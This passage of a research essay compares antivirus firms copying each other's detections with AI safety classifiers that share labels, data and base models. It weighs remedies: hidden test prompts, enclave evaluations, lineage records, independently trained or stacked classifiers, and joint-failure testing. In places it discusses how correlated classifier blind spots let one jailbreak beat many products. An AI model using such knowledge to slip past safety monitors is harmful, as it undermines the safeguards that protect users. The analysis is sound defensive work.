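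| Period in 2010 | Additional scanners flagging the file | Of these, scanners calling it Bredolab |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 6 | 5 |
| April | 8 | 5 |
| May | 8 | 4 |

A scanner reacting to something odd in the file would have had no reason to choose that name. Two products even kept the three letters Kaspersky had added to identify the variant. But the 22 scanners represent fewer than 22 separate decisions, because three belonged to McAfee and two to Trend Micro. Kaspersky had withdrawn its detection by early June.

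### ESET's objections

ESET, a competitor that had not flagged any of Kaspersky's ten files, thought the Moscow demonstration proved less than it seemed to. ESET's researchers wrote on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, that several firms had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one firm had labeled them all "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner, which the researchers thought was defensible as a short-term warning. A VirusTotal report also records results at a single moment, so it may include a false alarm that the antivirus firm removes after an analyst looks at the file.

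They suspected that the experiment had also done some harm. Reportedly, at least two products later flagged a trivial program made with the same programming tools as Kaspersky's files. If those products had begun treating traces of the tools as a sign of malware, the planted labels had affected files that were not part of the experiment.

Kalkuhl blamed cheap tests for the copying and wanted testers to run fewer files and watch how products handled them. ESET replied that the problem was a failure to validate samples, which could also affect a more elaborate test. But Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley said in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that they agreed on all the major points. Both considered multiple scanners useful for deciding what to analyze, but not a substitute for analysis.

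### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious claim from two anonymous former Kaspersky employees. They said the company had secretly tricked rivals into flagging legitimate files, which led some of the rivals' products to delete or disable important files on customers' computers. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said the campaign had run on and off for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013. They also said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller firms that he thought were copying his software.

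The company denied ever running such a campaign, and Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations "complete nonsense" in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015). The company said it had also been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party caused it to misclassify files from the Steam gaming service and two internet companies. Sharov, who had no commercial reason to defend the company, also doubted that it had deliberately attacked other firms.

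Whether or not the accusation against Kaspersky is true, somebody did exploit the industry's trust. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer software. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to that incident. Over the following months, Microsoft's staff found thousands of legitimate files that someone had altered to look malicious. AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that the whole industry was vulnerable because "our systems were based on trust".

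### What the industry changed

Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to share information and plan a response, according to Kaspersky Lab (2015). Security executives told Reuters that false alarms were much less of a problem by 2015, partly because firms were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on checks. AVG, for example, had built filters to screen out the bad samples.

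In *Doing The Homework*, Kaspersky describes how his company tests updates against a collection of clean software before release, and how it can still correct a false detection that reaches customers. When the product detects something on a customer's computer, it first checks a central database to see whether the detection is a known mistake. If it is, the product cancels the alarm without waiting for the next update.

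VirusTotal tightened its rules in May 2016. A company that wanted other scanners' verdicts through its automated service had to put its own scanner on the public site. New scanners also needed certification or independent reviews that met the standards of AMTSO, an industry body for antivirus testing. VirusTotal repeated its existing rule against copying rivals' detections without examining the files, and threatened to cut off companies that broke its rules.

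The new requirements mainly targeted companies that took verdicts and gave none back. They could not stop a contributing firm from copying, although its verdicts would now be public and so easier to compare with other firms'. Testers also gave firms a reason to be careful. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) counts products' mistakes on clean files, because a product that flags files too readily can easily score well in a test that uses only malware.

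### Why firms kept sharing

The firms that lost access in 2016 showed how much the industry depended on shared verdicts. Reuters' *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016) reports that Andreas Marx, who ran the testing firm AV-TEST, predicted their detection scores would drop. SentinelOne, one of these firms, said it had been cut off against its will and had bought a replacement feed. Cylance, another newer firm, gave up access voluntarily and said it had not suffered. SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars* reports that at least four such companies later joined AMTSO.

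No company could have analyzed everything alone. Even at one hour per file, VirusTotal's 400,000 daily submissions would have required 50,000 analysts working eight hours a day. Automation greatly reduces the work, but automated systems make mistakes too, and checking another firm's verdict is an easy way to find files that deserve a closer look.

A firm that receives a suspicious file from a rival can still examine it and disagree with the rival's verdict. The 2010 cascades happened because some firms accepted the verdict along with the file.

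### How closely scanners' labels match

Zhu, Shi and colleagues have since measured how often scanners give matching labels. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, they had 65 scanners on VirusTotal check 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Sixteen of the scanners fell into five groups with almost identical behavior. In the largest group, of six scanners, a typical pair gave nearly the same sequence of labels for 98% of the files.

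Much of this agreement arises legitimately, because some firms own several products and others license a competitor's scanning engine. *MalDICT* (2023) found 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree, and BitDefender was in Zhu and colleagues' group of six. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines scanners' labels, therefore counts related products as one vote when they assign the same label.

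Zhu and colleagues also looked for scanners that changed a label within a week of another scanner making the same change. A few, including F-Secure and Comodo, often followed many others, both when those scanners began flagging a file and when they stopped. Timing alone can't prove copying, since two firms may react separately to the same news.

Scanners can make the same mistakes even when firms don't copy each other. When the researchers disguised harmless programs with tools that legitimate developers use to protect their code, about three-quarters of the scanners flagged at least some of them, and about a quarter flagged more than 70%. Harmless programs without the disguise caused almost no false alarms. Many firms apparently used the same shortcut, treating disguised code as a sign of malware.

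*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) analyzed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 to find out how much agreement between antivirus scanners comes from direct links such as copying and licensing. Patterns typical of such links accounted for about 60% of the agreement. Independent scanners that are usually right would agree in much the same pattern, so this figure is not an estimate of copying. But the remaining 40% suggests that agreement also has other causes.

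Sharing also did not make all scanners alike. In *An Analysis of Android Malware*, the detections of any two scanners overlapped on at most 52% of the 2.47 million malicious samples.

### Where the comparison with safety classifiers holds

A safety classifier trained on another model's labels, as WildGuard was on GPT-4's, depends on that model much as an antivirus firm that copied detections depended on its rivals. In both cases, one system's mistake can spread to others if nobody checks the labels. Both problems already affect machine-learning malware detectors, many of which learn from antivirus verdicts. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Under Siege* that false verdicts carry over into these detectors and can make them flag legitimate apps.

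Agreement among antivirus scanners or AI models is also weak evidence that a label is correct. ESET described a test that accepted a file as malware if at least four scanners flagged it, although some of them might have copied the detection from others. At least one AI safety dataset similarly skipped human review when three language models agreed.

The comparison is weaker for isolated mistakes. Antivirus firms copied verdicts on particular files, so one wrong verdict was enough to cause a false alarm. A single wrong label in a classifier's training data seems to matter much less, judging by the audit of HH-RLHF.

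The biggest difference is that the antivirus experiments showed firms copying false alarms, while critics of shared safety classifiers worry mainly about copied misses. Copying other firms' alarms helps a scanner catch more malware. Suppose ten firms' scanners each miss 40% of malware and wrongly flag 0.1% of clean files, independently of one another.

| | Malware each firm misses | Clean files each firm wrongly flags |
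|---|---|---|
| Every firm works alone | 40% | 0.1% |
| Every firm copies all the others' alarms | 0.01% | 1% |
| Every firm adopts one firm's verdicts, both "malicious" and "clean" | 40%, the same files everywhere | 0.1%, the same files everywhere |

The firms in the 2010 experiments behaved somewhat like those in the second row. A classifier trained on one model's labels is closer to the third row, because it learns from the "safe" labels as well as the "unsafe" ones. Misses could therefore spread more easily among safety classifiers than they did among antivirus products, but the experiments with clean files can't confirm this.

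A recent dataset of add-ons for AI agents contains both a safeguard against this problem and a new source of it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 "skills", packages of instructions and code that tell an agent how to do a task. One scanner was VirusTotal, another looked for risky patterns in code and text, and the third used a language model to help judge what the instructions would let an agent do. Only 0.69% of the skills set off all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills set off just one. The scanners disagreed largely because they looked for different things, so each could catch risks that the others were not designed to detect.

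However, a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced the final verdict on almost every skill, and a classifier trained on those verdicts could learn GPT-5.5's mistakes. Koc and colleagues warn that the labels are not ground truth and plan to add a human-checked set with extra examples of skills the scanners disagree on.

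## Ways to keep common tests while varying the safeguards

Several proposals aim to keep AI systems comparable while making them less likely to fail together. Some testers already keep their test prompts secret, and governments have published guidance on recording how developers build AI systems. The other proposals have had little testing on safety classifiers.

### Hidden and regularly replaced test prompts

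Hidden prompts, such as AILuminate's official set, can still leak because a tester usually has to send them to the company that runs the model. The prompts can then end up in later training data, even if the company promises not to keep them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test items in about half of the 31 models it examined.

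Trask and colleagues tried a method in which neither side sees the other's secrets. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a selection of AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The procedure has five steps:

1. One party rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
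2. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both parties check that this is the software they expect.
3. The company uploads its model and the tester uploads the prompts.
4. Each party reviews the code that the other wants to run, and nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results.

The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review cost more. The pilot still required trust in Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud service. Google's services verified the fingerprint, and the testers couldn't inspect all of the model's code because some of it was proprietary. None of this is necessary for open models, which testers can run on their own computers.

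Outsiders can't check whether hidden prompts are fair. Hiding them also doesn't stop a company from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out. Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the one that scored highest.

Testers can reduce the problem by hiding only the prompts. The method, results and some example items of the language benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) are public. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) favors secret items with open procedures, and warns that a private test without open procedures or independent management is vulnerable to capture. Testers can also publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the prompts that no longer matches if anyone alters them. Outsiders could then confirm, without seeing the prompts,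 that two companies took the same test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests using these commitments for confidential test inputs.

Another option is to publish half the prompts and keep the rest private. A model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). This works only if the halves are equally difficult. Young's comparison of public and new prompts did not control for difficulty.

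Hidden prompts can also become less useful over time. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that developers gradually settle on methods that suit a widely used benchmark, even when they act in good faith. This can happen with a hidden test too, if they see their scores often enough. Writing new prompts takes scarce expert time, so a team from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University automated most of the work in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025). Their system gives every model the same new prompts, which were effective even on 13 models that had played no part in making them. But scores on new prompts aren't comparable with old scores unless testers run some of the older models on the new prompts.

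Hiding prompts may not help on every benchmark. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI companies, users, funders and regulators. Replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap between models' scores and users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks, but widened it on three. In the simulation, each private test rewards a slightly different mix of skills from its public version. For example, a medical test that mainly measured knowledge gave more credit for reasoning once it was private. The simulated companies were already strong at reasoning, so their scores rose without any benefit to users. Dave and colleagues chose these shifts and offer the results only as hypotheses. Testers could check whether real hidden tests have the same problem.

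### Published lineage records

A company that wants a second classifier needs to know whether it comes from the same model, data or labels as the first. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance in May on recording this information. The guidance extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to AI systems. Four of the guidance's 50 items would be especially useful for finding shared weaknesses.

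| Item in the record | What it could reveal about safety classifiers |
|---|---|
| Model description | Earlier models behind a classifier, such as Llama Guard behind Aegis Guard |
| Dataset dependency | Older datasets behind a new one, such as HH-RLHF behind WildGuard's data |
| Dataset provenance | Who or what supplied the labels, such as GPT-4 for much of WildGuard's data |
| System components | Which products contain the same classifier |

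If companies published the list of components in each product, outsiders could estimate how many services run each classifier. But the guidance is voluntary and doesn't require publication. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in 2023 that software bills of materials, which list a product's components, should cover AI models and their data.

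Existing documentation is incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to generate records for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average record scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, but every record got full marks for basic fields such as the version number. The section on training data, limitations and safety risks was only 19.5% complete on average, and about 39% of the records named a dataset.

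A developer who keeps notes while building a classifier can produce a record with little extra work. A small company that downloads the classifier can record only what the developer disclosed. But records don't have to expose private data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes records that use cryptographic codes to identify datasets without including their contents.

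The main weakness of this proposal is that lineage only roughly predicts which systems fail together. For example, a Google model and an apparently unrelated Writer model made nearly identical mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore argues that companies must measure independence for each pair of models, and measure it again whenever either model changes. Public records could also help attackers by showing which products use a classifier they have already beaten.

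### One written policy for separately trained classifiers

Several developers could train classifiers to enforce the same written policy, each using its own prompts, labels and base model. Their results would be easier to compare than those of today's classifiers, which may disagree simply because they follow different rules. Much of what this requires already exists. MLCommons has a written standard for 12 hazards, Anthropic generates training data from written rules, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input.

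Direct evidence that this would reduce shared failures is lacking. The closest evidence comes from *CorrectGuard* (2026), which tested versions of Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on the same inputs and found that each had a different pattern of right and wrong verdicts. That is encouraging, but classifiers with different overall patterns can still all miss the same few dangerous requests.

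Collecting separate data is expensive, which is one reason so many developers reused Anthropic's prompts. Every classifier that follows a common policy will let through the harms the policy leaves out.

### How separate the training has to be

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether someone with a single dataset can train several classifiers that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same input. They define the conjunctive error of k classifiers on an input x as:

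e(x) = 1 if all k classifiers get x wrong, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a classifier trained on a fresh dataset has probability q of getting a particular request wrong. If k developers each train on their own fresh dataset, the probability that all their classifiers get it wrong is qᵏ. For three developers and a q of 10%, that is 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues ask how close developers can come to this with a single dataset.

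Only more data can reliably fill a gap in the dataset. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, to bring the chance of a joint error on an input down to γ, the dataset must grow by a factor of at least a constant times log(1/γ). This holds for every training method that makes each classifier accurate. The increase is moderate because each tenfold reduction in the chance of a joint error takes roughly the same amount of extra data. The next table shows this for a kind of request that makes up one in a thousand requests.

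| Examples collected | Chance that none is of this kind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 4,600 | 1% |
| 6,900 | 0.1% |

Suppose three developers have 3,000 examples between them. The chance that all three lack this kind of request is 5%, whether they share the examples or divide them. But if each takes 1,000, each has a 37% chance of lacking it, compared with 5% if they share all 3,000. Pooling the data is therefore better than dividing it for gaps like this. Separate data is more useful against other faults, such as labeling errors from one source.

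Cohen and colleagues' theorem on retraining, which covers mistakes due to chance events in training, applies to stable training methods. Suppose a developer trains twice with the same random choices but different datasets, and the two classifiers give different verdicts on a request with probability at most s. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √s of datasets, k classifiers trained with new random choices are all wrong with probability at most:

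(2q + √s)ᵏ

With q at 10%, s at 1% and three classifiers, the limit is 0.3³, or 2.7%, for at least 90% of datasets. Stability helps to produce variety because, if changing the data rarely changes the verdict, most of the remaining mistakes depend on the random choices, and new choices give the classifier another chance to be right. Methods this stable need far more data than ordinary ones, so Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to give each classifier its own dataset.

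Dividing a fixed amount of training data between classifiers can still help. Under an earlier theorem that Cohen and colleagues reinterpret, two classifiers trained on separate halves of the data have a better worst-case guarantee against joint errors than copies of one classifier trained on all of it. The theorem assumes that every label is correct and that a perfect classifier is possible. Safety datasets don't meet these conditions because people often disagree about the labels.

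A shared base model can also undo the benefit of separate training. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that fine-tuning can't remove. If three developers use the same base, there is a 10% chance that all three classifiers have the blind spot. If they use three independently made bases, the chance is 0.1%.

Developers who follow one policy would therefore get little protection from retraining the same base model on the same prompts. They need new prompts to fill gaps in the data and different base models to avoid inherited blind spots. Even then, the theorems don't cover an attacker who searches for inputs that every classifier gets wrong.

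### A second classifier for high-risk requests

A developer could use one classifier for every request and add a second, of different lineage, for subjects such as biological weapons. If either classifier can block a request, the second catches some harmful requests that the first misses, but it also adds false refusals.

Suppose each classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, both block 0.04% of these requests, so together they block 2% + 2% − 0.04% = 3.96%. If their errors coincide completely, together they block only 2%. The table also assumes that each classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and that the correlation is the same for both kinds of error.

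| Correlation between errors | Harmless requests blocked | Extra false refusals per million harmless requests | Harmful requests that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96% | 19,600 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.98% | 9,800 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 10% |

Correlated errors between the two classifiers weaken protection but also limit false refusals, because a harmless request that both wrongly block counts as only one false refusal.

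Real classifiers' errors may be correlated to one degree when they wrongly block harmless requests and to another when they miss harmful ones. The ideal second classifier would wrongly block the same harmless requests as the first but miss different harmful ones. Developers should therefore measure the two correlations separately.

Using the second classifier only for high-risk subjects reduces both the number of requests it checks and the number of false refusals it adds. If 5% of harmless requests touch on such subjects, it checks 50,000 of every million harmless requests. With independent errors, it adds 980 false refusals instead of 19,600. But most of these would affect people such as biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate questions resemble harmful ones. They could be wrongly refused far more than 2% of the time, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of harmless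 prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

This arrangement also depends on recognizing which requests are high-risk. If a disguised request looks like an ordinary question, it never reaches the second classifier. A sorting tool shared by many companies would be another common point of failure.

*CorrectGuard* trains a small model to estimate, from a request and a classifier's verdict, whether the verdict is correct. This gives developers a different way to choose which requests need a second check, and they could send doubtful cases to another classifier or to a person. The method works even with closed classifiers because it needs only their verdicts, but each classifier needs its own estimator, trained on examples with known answers.

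Tests of combined general-purpose models have had mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote loses those correct answers when most of the models are wrong. Letting any one classifier block a request would catch harmful requests that the others missed, but it would also block every request that any classifier flagged by mistake. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixed groups of AI judges made errors different enough for voting to help, although the judges were not fully independent because their training data overlapped.

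The developer has to test the actual combination of classifiers, not just choose the two that differ most, because earlier research that Alotaibi and Ahmed review found that such differences predict a group's accuracy only imperfectly. This testing may cost a small company more than the second classifier itself, since several good ones are free to download.

### Testing groups of models

Testers can use common tests to find shared failures if they keep each system's result on each prompt. They could then report how often systems fail on the same prompts, alongside each system's own score, and estimate how well the group as a whole resists adversarial attacks.

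Comparing results on a fixed set of prompts takes little work. After running 18 classifiers once each, a tester can compare all 153 pairs without running anything again. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) used this approach to look for "synchronized failure" among three models from different developers, reusing answers the models had already given. Searching for attacks that beat many systems takes much more work, but gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do.

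Testers can report joint failures without revealing hidden prompts by publishing only the counts. They need to test complete products where possible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* warns that a standard test setting may differ from the one in which a company uses its system. For example, two products might share a classifier that misses some harmful requests, but one of them might have other safeguards that stop those requests.

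It is less clear who would act on the results. Suppose a tester finds that 40 products miss the same harmful requests. Each company would have to pay to replace its classifier, while much of the benefit would go to other companies and the public. Without pressure from regulators or large customers, many would probably keep the classifiers they have. Naming the products would increase the pressure, but it would also tell attackers which products the same attack is likely to work on.

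### Incident reports that each developer checks

Developers who discover a blind spot can warn others, but the antivirus industry's experience shows why recipients shouldn't just copy the sender's judgment. A useful report would include the request, the system's response and why the sender considers the response a failure. Each recipient would then test its own system and label the request under its own policy before changing anything.

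The G7 guidance takes a small step in this direction by including a link from each system's record to a database of known vulnerabilities. But the link can lead to the developer's own list, and the guidance doesn't create an exchange between companies. The working group warns that these records aren't enough unless companies connect them to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Good lineage records would also show whom to warn first. For example, someone who found a consistent error in WildGuard's labels could alert the developers of PolyGuard and GuardReasoner, who used its data.

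The reports are a security risk, because a leaked collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers against every developer who hadn't yet responded. Restricting access would reduce the risk but might exclude small developers, who have the most to gain from other companies' discoveries. These developers also have the fewest people to check reports, so they may be the most tempted to accept them without checking.

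Even with careful checking, if every developer trains on the same reported requests, those requests become another shared dataset with its own gaps. Developers could reduce this problem by using the requests only as tests and writing their own training examples of each weakness.
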